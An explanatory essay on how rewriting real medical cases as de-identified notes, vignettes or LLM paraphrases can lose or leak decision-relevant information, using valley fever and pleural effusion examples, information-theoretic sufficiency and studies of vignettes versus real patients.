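# Does rewriting real cases preserve what AI models need to learn from them?

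## How and why real cases are rewritten for models

A case is a written record of a situation in which a doctor, judge or engineer had to decide something, together with the decision or its outcome. Developers use cases to train and test AI models. In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's answers are close to the recorded decisions. In testing, those numbers stay fixed, and the developer counts how often the model answers correctly on cases that were not used in training.

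People often change the text of a real case before giving it to a model. They may remove names, condense three pages into a paragraph, or have a language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text) rewrite all of it. In real use, the model then receives raw input, such as an unedited note or a message that a patient typed on a phone. Most of the evidence on the effects of these changes comes from medicine, where researchers have compared written cases with real patients since at least the 1980s. Cases from office work are starting to be changed in similar ways. OpenAI has asked contractors for real files from past jobs, along with the request behind each one, and has given them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to anonymize private data, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

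### One note in four versions

Here is an invented emergency-department note, in the shorthand that a tired doctor might use.

> Ellen Marsh, 46F, 118 Cutler Rd, Bakersfield CA. Seen 9/14/25. Cough, fever, tired x 9d, legs and back ache. Urgent care 9/8 gave azithro, no better. BP 128/76 HR 104 RR 20 T 38.4 SpO2 95% RA. CXR: RLL opacity, likely pneumonia, cannot exclude mass.
>
> Decision: send blood test for valley fever.

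"Azithro" is azithromycin, an antibiotic. The string of numbers gives blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen, and the last line describes a shadow in the lower right lung on a chest X-ray. "Likely" and "cannot exclude" are hedges, words that show how sure the writer is. Valley fever is a lung infection people get by breathing in the spores of a soil fungus (CDC, *About Valley Fever*).

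The first kind of rewriting is de-identification. Bold type marks the changes.

> **XXXX**, 46F, **XXXX**, CA. Seen **XXXX** 2025. Cough, fever, tired x 9d, legs and back ache. Urgent care **XXXX** gave azithro, no better. BP 128/76 HR 104 RR 20 T 38.4 SpO2 95% RA. CXR: RLL opacity, likely pneumonia, cannot exclude mass.

The rewritten case keeps most of the medicine and the state, but it drops the city. It also loses some timing that is easy to overlook. The two original dates showed that the patient had not improved six days after getting the antibiotic, which means something different from not improving after one day.

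A teacher or exam writer might then turn the de-identified note into a vignette, a short description of a case used to teach or test a decision.

> A 46-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with nine days of cough, fever and fatigue **despite a course of azithromycin**. Her temperature is 38.4 °C and her oxygen saturation is 95 percent. A chest X-ray **shows right lower lobe pneumonia**. **What is the best next step?**

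This version also omits the mention of California, the aching legs and back, several vital signs and the possible mass. It presents the pneumonia as certain rather than likely. "A course" suggests that she finished the tablets, but the doctor never wrote that she did.

The third version comes from a language model. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rephrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records. Their instruction asked for "a diverse paraphrase" in the high-quality English of medical professionals. Applied to the de-identified note, it might yield this:

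> **Ms. Jane Doe**, a 46-year-old woman living in California, presented in 2025 with nine days of cough, fever and fatigue, along with leg and back pain. Azithromycin from an urgent care clinic had not helped. Her heart rate was 104, her **respiratory rate was 128**, her temperature was 38.4 °C and her oxygen saturation was 95 percent on room air. A chest X-ray **confirmed** right lower lobe pneumonia but could not exclude a mass.

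The three errors in bold copy real ones listed by Liu and colleagues: a made-up "Mr. John Doe", a blood pressure of 142 that became a breathing rate, and an MRI said to have "confirmed" what was only likely. Putting all three in one paragraph makes the models look less accurate than they are. In a check of 25 rephrased notes, the originals supported 90 percent of one model's factual claims and 97 percent of another's. But the errors read as smoothly as the rest, and a reader without the original would have trouble spotting that "confirmed" was wrong.

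A language model writes the last version from a few supplied facts, such as "valley fever, woman in her forties, emergency department", rather than from a full original case. This version has no bold type because the whole text is new.

> A 44-year-old woman has had fever, dry cough, night sweats and joint pain for two weeks. She recently returned from an archaeological dig in Arizona, where she was caught in a dust storm. She has tender red lumps on both shins. A chest X-ray shows an infiltrate in the right lower lobe. The decision is to send a blood test for valley fever.

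Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) describe this label-first method in their survey of such work, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*. The developer fixes the answer in the prompt, and the model writes a text to match. They also warn that simple prompting is prone to "stereotyped phrasing". The invented case shows how that could matter, because every clue in it points to the answer, whereas real patients are vaguer. In a study of clinic patients in Tucson, Arizona, *Coccidioidomycosis as a Common Cause of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Valdivia, Nix and colleagues, 2006), only 3 of the 16 people with valley fever had any rash. A model trained on many cases like the generated one could learn to recognize the disease by dust storms and red shins, and never learn to check the patient's address.

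### Why people rewrite cases

Privacy law explains the first version. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, limits what hospitals may share, and the US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (HHS, 2012) describes how they can de-identify records under it. One permitted method, summarized in TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every geographic unit smaller than a state, which is why the first version keeps "CA" but omits "Bakersfield".

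Liu and colleagues say that rephrasing a real note "forfeits privacy protection", because even if no sentence survives intact, the new text is still an alternative version of one real patient's record. Generated cases are safer in principle. Apartsin and Aperstein name privacy as the main reason for making them, because developers can share a text with no real patient behind it, but they add that synthetic notes as useful as real ones may inherit some of the real notes' privacy risk.

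Scarcity is a separate motive, and it would remain even if every patient consented to the use of their records. Records contain few cases of rare diseases, and having experts label cases by hand is slow and expensive. According to Apartsin and Aperstein, the public collections that pair medical consultations with notes hold from tens to a few hundred encounters each. Some languages and settings have no labelled data at all. For example, no labelled set of Hebrew discharge summaries existed, so one project in their survey had a language model write 518 of them, with 1,222 clinical decisions already marked in the text.

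Developers also rewrite clinical notes because they are full of abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. Liu and colleagues compare the notes to web pages, which developers already rephrase on a large scale to get cleaner training text. Other developers make clean text messier. In another project from the Apartsin and Aperstein survey, a model added repetition, digressions and personal stories to 1,200 clean symptom descriptions to match how real patients talk.

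Teaching is the oldest reason for rewriting real cases. A vignette gives every student the same problem and leaves out whatever would distract from it. But a doctor with a real patient has to find the facts that matter among those that don't, and the writer of a vignette has already done that part of the work.

### Surface detail and decision-relevant structure

All four kinds of rewriting assume that some features of a case, called surface detail, can change without changing the right decision. The rest is decision-relevant structure, which is what the right decision depends on: the facts, their timing, their certainty and their relations to one another.

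The distinction draws heavily on a small experiment in physics teaching. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how similarly they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. The experts and novices made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but grouped the problems differently. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved using the law of conservation of energy. The experts also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for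 the novices.

Chi and colleagues distinguished a physics problem's surface structure (its objects, physics terms and physical layout) from its deep structure (the law that applies to it). They then wrote 20 new problems so that ones with the same objects needed different laws. One pair was identical except for the question asked. The four sortings they describe in detail, from a beginner's to a professor's, broadly matched their predictions. The beginner grouped the problems by objects, and the professor grouped them almost entirely by law.

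The main sort had only sixteen participants, and later studies found a less clear contrast between experts and novices. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface similarity clearly hurt the experts' judgments too, and that novices could sometimes use principles. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the task with three whole classes and reported findings that contrast with the original. The idea has remained influential despite these results. In *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) credits the 1981 paper with establishing the surface-versus-deep view and setting off a "plethora" of follow-up studies.

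In the 1981 paper, Chi and colleagues also asked two physicists which features had led them to a principle. The physicists named features that no problem stated outright, such as "no external forces" or a "before and after situation". They inferred these from ordinary wording, such as a remark about neglecting friction. When experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. So an editor cannot isolate the structure of a case by deleting whatever a beginner would notice, because experts use some of those same words to identify that structure.

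Whether a feature matters also depends on the question. In the pair of problems that differed only in the question, the physical situation was the same but the relevant law changed. Similarly, a radiologist can ignore the address in the emergency note when deciding whether the X-ray shows a shadow, but a doctor deciding what caused the shadow cannot. Herrick, Trondle and Febles (2020), in *Coccidioidomycosis (Valley Fever) in Primary Care*, write that a doctor can essentially rule the disease out in someone who has not lived in or recently travelled to a region where the fungus grows. For those who have, it is a common possibility. Valdivia and colleagues found it in 16 of 55 Tucson patients with pneumonia-like illness, or 29 percent (the sample is small, with a plausible range of 16 to 44 percent). Muscle pain was the only symptom on their checklist that clearly differed, affecting 69 percent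 of the valley fever patients and 23 percent of the others, and no combination of signs was reliable enough for a diagnosis.

The state name preserves some of this evidence, and the county would preserve much more. KQED's *Valley Fever Cases Are on the Rise in California* reports that about a third of the state's cases in the first half of 2024 were in Kern County, which includes Bakersfield and has a little over 2 percent of California's people. The county's rate was therefore roughly 14 times the statewide rate. Leaving out the date also removes evidence, because most people breathe in the fungus in late summer and fall and become ill one to three weeks later, according to the California Department of Public Health (2025). Doctors miss the disease even when they see the patient in person. Herrick and colleagues estimate that 60 to 80 percent of patients are first given antibiotics, which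 don't work against a fungus. In June 2026, ABC30's *Study highlights delays in Valley fever diagnosis and urges clinician awareness* reported new research on late diagnoses in California's Central Valley.

If a developer now attaches the original decision, the valley fever test, to the vignette, the result is an unfair test question. Almost nothing in the text favors valley fever over ordinary pneumonia, so a model that suggests a different antibiotic would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. As a training example, the vignette would push the model toward valley fever for any woman whose pneumonia outlasts one antibiotic, whether she lives in Bakersfield or Boston. The same vignette would have worked well enough if the decision had been whether she needed extra oxygen.

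### Two questions

Asking whether rewriting "preserves" a case therefore combines two questions. The first is whether the rewritten case still contains the information needed to make the decision. The second is whether a model that learned from rewritten cases works on raw inputs.

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained and tested one set of models on rephrased notes and another set on the originals. They avoided training on one kind of note and testing on the other because differences in writing style would have confounded the result. This is a sensible way to test whether the information survived rewriting, but it cannot show how a model trained on tidy prose handles shorthand like "RLL opacity". Apartsin and Aperstein regard training on synthetic text and testing on real text as the most decisive evidence on that question, and they concede that almost all of their thirteen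 case studies lack it.

In the project that made symptom descriptions messier, the model that did best under heavy noise named the right disease for 97.1 percent of clean descriptions and 87.1 percent of the noisiest ones, while a simple word-counting method fell from 93.8 to 77.5 percent. The correct diagnosis for each case stayed the same. The drops may have come from the digressions or from symptoms lost in the rewriting, and the accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

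## What it means for a rewritten case to preserve a decision

To tell a lost symptom from a merely unfamiliar sentence, a developer first needs a definition of what a rewriting has to keep. Statistics has one. Let X be the original text of a case, T the rewritten text and Y the correct answer, such as whether the patient turned out to have valley fever. The rewriting is sufficient for Y if, for every case,

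P(Y | T) = P(Y | X)

Someone who reads T should give each possible answer the same probability as someone who reads X, assuming both readers make perfect use of the text. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, express the same condition in terms of information and note that any one-to-one recoding satisfies it. For example, a hospital's notes would still be sufficient if they were all printed backwards, although doctors would find them hard to read.

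*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) points out that the original text is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone is no reason to rewrite it. Developers usually want a sufficient text that leaves out most of the rest. Achille and Soatto call a sufficient version minimal when it retains as little information about the original as possible, and they call a feature a nuisance when it affects the data but carries no information about the answer. Surface detail is a nuisance. Two features that each look like nuisances can still matter together. In the valley fever note, the six-day gap between visits matters, though neither date means much by itself.

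*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* defines sufficiency in terms of decisions. A version of the data is sufficient if the best decision rule that uses it has the same expected loss as the best rule that uses the original. This condition is easier to meet than preserving probabilities, because a probability can change a lot without crossing the threshold at which a doctor would act.

### "Possible effusion"

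In an invented example, radiologists wrote 1,000 chest X-ray reports on patients who might have a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. They used three phrases, and later tests showed which patients had an effusion.

| Radiologist's phrase | Reports | Patients with an effusion | Probability of an effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion" | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| "possible effusion" | 200 | 80 | 40% |
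| "no effusion" | 400 | 8 | 2% |

A doctor who treats whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 will treat only the first group. This decision is right for 360 patients in the first group, 120 in the second and 392 in the third. That is 87.2 percent of all patients, the most anyone can get right from these phrases alone.

Now suppose a rewriter tidies the reports by changing every "possible effusion" to "effusion". The word now covers 600 patients, of whom 440 have an effusion, so the probability of an effusion is 73 percent. The doctor treats all 600 and is right for 832 of the 1,000 patients (83.2 percent). Accuracy falls by only four points, but the doctor now treats 200 patients differently, 80 of them for the better and 120 for the worse.

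If the decision is whether to order a scan, the same rewriting may do no harm. When a missed effusion is m times as bad as a needless intervention, the doctor should act if the probability of effusion exceeds 1/(1 + m). A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. For a harmless scan, the doctor might consider a miss a little over twice as bad and use a threshold of 0.3. With the original reports, the doctor scans the "effusion" patients, who have a 90 percent probability of effusion, and the "possible effusion" patients, who have a 40 percent probability. With the rewritten reports, the probability is 73 percent for all 600 of these patients, so the doctor scans the same people.

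But the rewriting does serious harm when the procedure is risky and the threshold is 0.8. Using the original reports, the doctor would operate on the 400 patients whose reports said plainly that they had an effusion. Using the rewritten ones, a doctor who knows that "effusion" is right only 73 percent of the time would operate on nobody. Removing the hedge from the 200 uncertain reports also makes the 400 confident ones less useful, because a reader can no longer tell which they are.

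Overstated diagnoses also occur in real records, and researchers have begun to track how they spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted unsupported diagnoses into patient records. A language model then summarized each altered record and a control version with similar rephrasing but no inserted diagnosis. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. An error counted as passed on only if the diagnosis appeared in the altered record's summary but not in the control's. In one pair, the clinician found the condition in both summaries, so the inserted text could not be the cause.

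### Loss and leakage

The fall from 87.2 to 83.2 percent illustrates a general rule called the data processing inequality:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Of the 1,000 patients, 448 have an effusion, so before reading a report a doctor has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about each patient, nearly as much as for a coin toss. The original reports remove 0.55 bits of that uncertainty on average, while the reports without "possible" remove 0.43.

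The inequality holds provided the rewriter knows nothing about Y beyond what is in X. The rewriter may still make random choices. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020), a representation is a function of the input and independent noise, which fits a language model that words the same note differently each time. General medical knowledge doesn't break the condition either. A model may know how often people with heart failure develop effusions, but the ideal reader of X knows that too. Separate information about how this patient turned out would break the condition.

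*The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) derives the inequality by splitting the information in both texts together in two ways:

I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y | X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y | T)

Rearranging the last two expressions gives

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y | X) − I(X;Y | T)

The term I(T;Y | X) is leakage, the information about the answer that the rewritten case adds for someone who has already read the original. It is zero if the rewriter worked from X alone. The final term, I(X;Y | T), is loss, the information about the answer that the original adds for someone who has read only the rewritten case. Loss can't be negative, so without leakage the rewritten case can't contain more information about the answer than the original. The two then contain equal amounts only when the loss is zero, which happens when T is sufficient.

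A writer who knows the outcome can break the rule. Suppose someone preparing the effusion reports for a training set already has the later test results, and changes each "possible effusion" to "effusion" or "no effusion" to match them. "Effusion" now appears in the reports of 480 patients, 440 of whom have one, and "no effusion" in the reports of 520, 8 of whom have one. Accuracy on the rewritten reports rises to 95.2 percent. No model can reach that figure on the raw reports, where 200 patients are still listed as "possible effusion".

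The writer has leaked 0.19 bits and lost 0.01, so the total rises from 0.55 to 0.73 bits. The small loss comes from mixing 80 certain diagnoses with 400 fairly confident ones, which the reader can't tell apart. Like the earlier rewriting, this one doesn't meet the definition of sufficiency, because a patient whose original report supported a probability of 40 percent now has a report that supports either 92 or 1.5 percent.

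Leakage can also cancel the effect of loss on accuracy. Suppose the writer knows the outcome for only 40 of the "possible" patients, all of them healthy. The writer changes their reports to "no effusion" and changes the other 160 to "effusion". The doctor now treats 560 patients, 440 of them correctly, and rightly leaves 432 untreated. Accuracy is 87.2 percent, the same as on the originals, so a developer who compared only the two scores would not notice that the rewrite had removed every hedge and leaked 40 test results.

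The inequality doesn't apply to the label-first method that Apartsin and Aperstein describe, because that method has no original X and generates the text from Y.

Even without leakage, the total in bits is a poor guide to any single decision. If a cautious rewriter changes every "possible effusion" in the original reports to "no effusion", the reports retain 0.44 bits, slightly more than the 0.43 left after changing "possible" to "effusion". The treatment decision also stays at 87.2 percent. But the probability of effusion after a report of "no effusion" is now 15 percent, which is below the threshold for a scan, so the doctor misses 80 more effusions. Changing "possible" to "effusion" retains less information but is better for deciding whom to scan.

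Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, discuss the more surprising result that one source of signals can carry more mutual information than another, whatever the mix of cases, and still be worse for some decision. The ordering in their title comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1951 that one signal is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if someone could produce the second from the first without further knowledge of the truth. So if a developer rewrites from X alone, an ideal reader can't make any decision better from the rewrite than from X. The developer has to name specific decisions and check each one to find out which will go worse.

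### Four combinations of training and test text

Real reports contain too many different phrases for developers to count outcomes for each one, so they train a model and use its accuracy as a stand-in for the information in the text. They can train on the original or rewritten version of the cases and test on either, which gives four combinations. The table shows the accuracy of a model that treats when the probability reaches 0.5, for the rewriter who removed the hedges and for the writer who knew all the test results.

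| Training text | Test text | Every "possible" becomes "effusion" | Writer resolves each "possible" from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 83.2% | 95.2% |
| Original | Rewritten | 83.2% | 95.2% |
| Rewritten | Original | 83.2% or 87.2% | 83.2% or 87.2% |

Training and testing a model on the original reports gives the baseline. Scores depend on the model as well as on the reports, so a weak model can make a bad rewriting look harmless. A model that ignored the word "possible" would score 83.2 percent on both the originals and the reports without hedges, and its developer would see no loss.

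Training and testing on rewritten cases measures how much information remains that the model can use. Liu and colleagues compared this combination with the baseline. Their instructions to the rephrasing models included no outcomes or labels, so leaked answers were unlikely to hide a loss of information. A score above the baseline would be harder to interpret, because it might come from leakage or from rewriting that made the text easier for a limited model to use.

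But this combination doesn't measure transfer to raw text. Liu and colleagues argue that their models should apply to real notes because the labels, such as diagnosis codes, were real in both settings. Real labels are necessary for that, but they can't teach a model to read a style of writing that is missing from its training data. In the effusion example, neither rewritten set contains the phrase "possible effusion", so a model trained on either one hasn't learned how to classify the 200 raw reports that use it. If it classifies them all as "effusion", it scores 83.2 percent on the raw reports, and if it classifies them all as "no effusion", it scores 87.2 percent. Its developer would not have learned of this problem from the 95.2 percent score on the outcome-informed reports.

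Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) introduced the direct test of transfer, which they called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real", in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They worked with generated measurements, including signals from intensive care, not text. They split the real data before training the generator so that the test patients couldn't influence the generated examples. Rewritten cases need the same precaution, because a paraphrase of a test patient's note in the training set would give the model an unfair advantage.

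They also tried the reverse, training on real data and testing on generated data, and considered it less informative. A generator may produce only a few typical examples of each kind, which a model trained on the full range of real ones will recognize easily. On images of handwritten digits, a network scored 99.1 percent when trained and tested on real images, 98.8 percent when trained on real images and tested on generated ones, and 97.5 percent when trained on generated images and tested on real ones. Similarly, a model trained on real patients might correctly diagnose every case in a set of stereotyped valley fever stories, even if those stories would be poor training material.

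Testing on real data can also miss unrealistic training cases. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) notes that a model can do well on real examples even if its training set contained unrealistic ones, as long as it also contained realistic ones. A good score shows that the training set as a whole was useful, but not that every case in it was realistic.

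The four scores are most useful together. If a model trained on rewritten cases does badly on originals, the rewriting may have lost information, or the model may handle unfamiliar text poorly. Unfamiliar text is the better explanation if a second test, on rewritten cases, matches the baseline and leakage is unlikely. Some studies train on a mix of original and rewritten cases and test on originals, as Liu and colleagues did in a separate experiment that they likened to training on synthetic text and testing on real text. Because the model has seen real notes and needn't rely on the rewritten ones, this design shows whether rewritten cases are a useful addition to the originals, but not whether they can replace them. A hospital that can't share its originals needs to know whether they can.

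### Similarity, facts and decisions

An easier method is to compare the two texts directly. ROUGE, a standard family of measures, scores texts by the words or phrases they share. Suppose the original is "Chest X-ray shows possible small right pleural effusion". If a rewriter deletes "possible", the simplest word-overlap score is 93 percent. If the rewriter writes "There may be a little fluid around the right lung", which keeps the meaning and the doubt, the score is 11 percent. BERTScore, another common measure, compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can raise the score. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, different rephrasing instructions greatly changed the similarity scores but had very little effect on the accuracy of later predictions.

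Similarity can help predict whether a rewrite preserves a decision, at least for broad judgments about whole texts. In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) used software to classify news articles and their summaries by sentiment, emotion, policy and whether ChatGPT had written them, then checked how often the two labels matched. They proposed estimating the mutual information between articles and summaries to predict this. Across many summarizing models, their measure had correlations of 0.56 to 0.63 with the match rates on the four tasks. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that looks for words in the same order, had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56. BERTScore had higher correlations than both on all four tasks, from 0.58 to 0.75.

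These correlations measure a summarizer's average performance, so they are little help in judging a single altered report. Darrin and colleagues also treated the label on the full article as correct. That is reasonable for checking whether a summary matches its source, but it can't distinguish a misleading summary from one that leaks the true answer, because both would count as disagreements.

The information shared by long texts is also hard to measure. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) checked a newer estimator by pairing some summaries with the wrong articles, which should make the estimate fall as the share of mismatches grows. Even a perfect estimate would measure how much T reveals about X, but a doctor needs to know how much T reveals about Y.

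Fact-by-fact checking comes closer to what matters. Liu and colleagues had a language model break each note into short factual claims and then calculated two scores:

precision = claims in the rewritten note that the original supports ÷ all claims in the rewritten note

recall = claims in the original that the rewritten note supports ÷ all claims in the original

Low precision suggests that the rewrite invented or altered facts, and low recall suggests that it left some out. Both scores depend on the checker's judgment, as the change from "possible effusion" to "effusion" shows. A strict checker would mark "effusion" as unsupported, because the radiologist called it only possible. For recall, the same checker could reasonably decide that a definite effusion implies a possible one and mark nothing as missing. The scores also count every claim equally. One model's rephrased notes contained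 68 claims on average, so one wrong claim would lower precision by about 1.5 points, whether it concerned a tumor or a trivial detail.

Clinicians can judge how much each fact matters. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) defines a "pertinent omission" as missing information that could directly affect decisions about a patient's care. If a specialist recommends that the family doctor arrange a bone-density scan, leaving that out of the family doctor's summary is a pertinent omission, because the doctor has to act on it. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only "potentially pertinent". A single pertinent omission lowers the thoroughness score to 3 out of 5. This approach is close to the decision-based definition of sufficiency, but it uses a clinician's judgment instead of the probabilities.

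That judgment varies between clinicians. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a new detection method had found in 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both thought mattered.

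Language models are cheaper reviewers, but they have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a test of eight ways of using them to tell a flawed clinical note from a clean copy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The best design did somewhat better on critical omissions, at 0.68. An automatic check of a rewritten case is therefore more likely to catch an invented effusion than an omitted one.

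The most direct way to test whether a rewrite preserves a decision is to have a person or model make the decision from each version. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, call a summary decision-faithful if it leads a model to the same decision as the full text. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's later average rating from its first ten online reviews, then gave it only summaries of those reviews. The mean squared difference from its full-text predictions was 0.34 and 0.37 for two standard summarizing programs and 0.36 for randomly chosen sentences, so the programs did little or no better than random selection.

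Hsu and Tan's method chose sentences to keep the model's prediction the same, and the difference fell to 0.0005. Such a low figure is unsurprising, because the same model helped choose the sentences and then judged the result. Their test with people is more convincing. Participants saw summaries for two restaurants with equal early ratings and guessed which would do better later. Of the four kinds of summary tested, only those from Hsu and Tan's method helped people beat chance.

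A rewrite that works for one decision or one reader may not work for another. Pu (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, found that summaries helped people with tasks that need an overall judgment of a text, but were less effective for answering questions about it. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, asked three experienced investors and three language models to pick shares using only a daily market report. With end-of-day reports, all three models were most accurate using journalists' transcripts, while all three investors were most accurate using a version written by GPT-4o. The experiment covered only 30 days, and the investors averaged fewer than four trades per end-of-day report, so the difference may be partly luck. Even so, a developer should test a rewrite with the readers it is meant for, whether they are models or doctors.

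Medical studies have used parts of this design. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* tested how models chose between two ways of replacing a heart valve when given either the original medical reports or short summaries the team wrote by hand. The team repeated each request ten times, which helps separate the effect of the text from a model's ordinary inconsistency. The summary template recorded each patient characteristic as present, absent or a specific value, with no obvious place for "possible". The comparison could therefore combine the effect of shortening the text with the effect of losing expressions of uncertainty.

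In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered questions about eight patients' records, sometimes with the record alone and sometimes with a model-written summary beside it. This tests whether a summary helps a doctor who can still consult the record. Testing whether the summary is sufficient would have required physicians to answer from the summary alone.

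A full test would show each doctor half the cases in original form and half rewritten, never the same patient twice, and would compare every decision with the known answer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 87.2 to 83.2 percent accuracy in the effusion example, researchers would need roughly 1,200 decisions on each version. They could learn more from fewer cases by checking which patients' treatment changed, because rewriting in that example changed 200 of every 1,000 decisions but reduced the number of correct ones by only 40. To interpret those changes, they would also need to know how often two doctors disagree when they read the same report.

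## Written case vignettes compared with real patients

A doctor who decides differently about a written case and a real patient may just be inconsistent, since doctors also vary when they judge the same written case twice. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, Kirwan and Currey gave seven rheumatologists the same 50 written cases twice, a year apart, and asked whether each patient had improved or deteriorated. The correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was only 0.76 even when the doctors judged duplicate cases on the same occasion.

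The series began with *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I. Rheumatologists' opinions* (Kirwan and colleagues, 1983), which surveyed a fifth of British rheumatologists about rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Their opinions varied widely about the importance of every measure of disease activity. To study what doctors decide, as well as what they say matters, Kirwan and colleagues wrote "paper patients" based on real ones. Assessments of the paper patients correlated at 0.901 with assessments of the same patients in person.

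That is high, but a correlation can't detect a consistent shift. Suppose a doctor changes a patient's drugs whenever disease activity exceeds 50 on a 100-point scale, and rates every patient exactly 10 points lower on paper than in person. The correlation would be a perfect 1, yet on paper the doctor would not change the drugs of any patient they would have rated between 50 and 60 in person.

*Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'* suggests why the paper version worked so well. Two rheumatologists judged real and paper patients, and a formula using only three clinical variables explained over 94 percent of the variance in their judgments. Everything else, including the doctors' inconsistency and anything missing from the form, accounted for less than 6 percent. Rheumatoid arthritis suits this approach because doctors already record it in standard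 measurements, such as counts of swollen joints. However, someone has to examine the joints to get these measurements, and paper cases already include the results.

The result therefore supports using written cases only where the form already includes the cues that doctors use. It doesn't support the valley fever vignette, which left out where the patient lived. An editor also can't find the right cues just by asking doctors, because the two rheumatologists' formulas differed markedly from each other and from the doctors' own accounts of how they judged. A form based on one doctor's account could omit a cue that the other needed, or one that the first used without realizing it.

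### The same emergency on paper

In a French study, *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) rewrote 66 real case files on severe bleeding after childbirth, from seven maternity units, as vignettes. They changed everything that might identify the case and presented each one in stages. After each stage, the obstetrician chose treatments from a fixed list. Thirty obstetricians each answered four vignettes, without knowing that two were based on patients they had treated at least a year earlier and two on other obstetricians' patients.

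In vignettes based on their own patients, the obstetricians' final choice of treatment matched what they had really done in 49 of 60 cases (82 percent). In vignettes based on other doctors' patients, it matched what the other doctor had done in only 29 of 60 (48 percent). Clues in the text about the original treatment can't easily explain this difference, since both groups of vignettes came from the same kind of file. Memory is also an unlikely explanation. When asked to pick the two vignettes closest to their own past cases, only one of the 30 obstetricians picked exactly the right two, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing.

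So the vignettes preserved enough for doctors to repeat most of their own decisions, including those on which they differed from colleagues. The 48 percent figure is also a reason not to assume that one doctor's decision is the "right" answer. If a developer had used the original obstetrician's decisions to grade a second obstetrician on the same cases, the second would have failed about half the time, even if the vignettes had lost no information.

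Agreement on the whole sequence of treatments was lower, at 72 percent for the doctors' own cases. In five of the 17 mismatches, the obstetrician had removed the uterus immediately in the real case but chose to try something else first in the vignette. Rousseau and colleagues point out that a vignette can't fully reproduce the urgency and stress of the situation, and that doctors may give the answer they know the guidelines recommend. Five more mismatches involved a balloon-like device to stop the bleeding, which had become common between the time of the real cases and the survey.

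### Actors, vignettes and charts

Some researchers train actors to present the same illness to every doctor, because nobody knows exactly what a real patient would have told a different doctor. For *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), Peabody and colleagues sent actors unannounced to the clinics of 20 randomly chosen physicians at two American veterans' hospitals. The physicians also answered vignettes that matched the actors' scripts, and the team scored the medical records that the physicians wrote after the actors' visits. Each score was the percentage of recommended steps that the physician completed, such as asking a particular question or ordering a test.

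Over eight cases each, physicians averaged 76.2 percent with the actors, 71.0 percent on the vignettes and 65.6 percent in the charts. Seeing an actor with the same case first didn't seem to affect their vignette answers.

A larger study of 116 physicians at four sites had similar results: 73 percent with actors, 68 percent on computer vignettes and 63 percent from charts. The cases covered chronic lung disease, diabetes, vascular disease and depression, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004). Each had a simple version and a harder one, in which the patient also had high blood pressure or high cholesterol. The vignettes followed the usual order of a visit, from taking a history to planning treatment.

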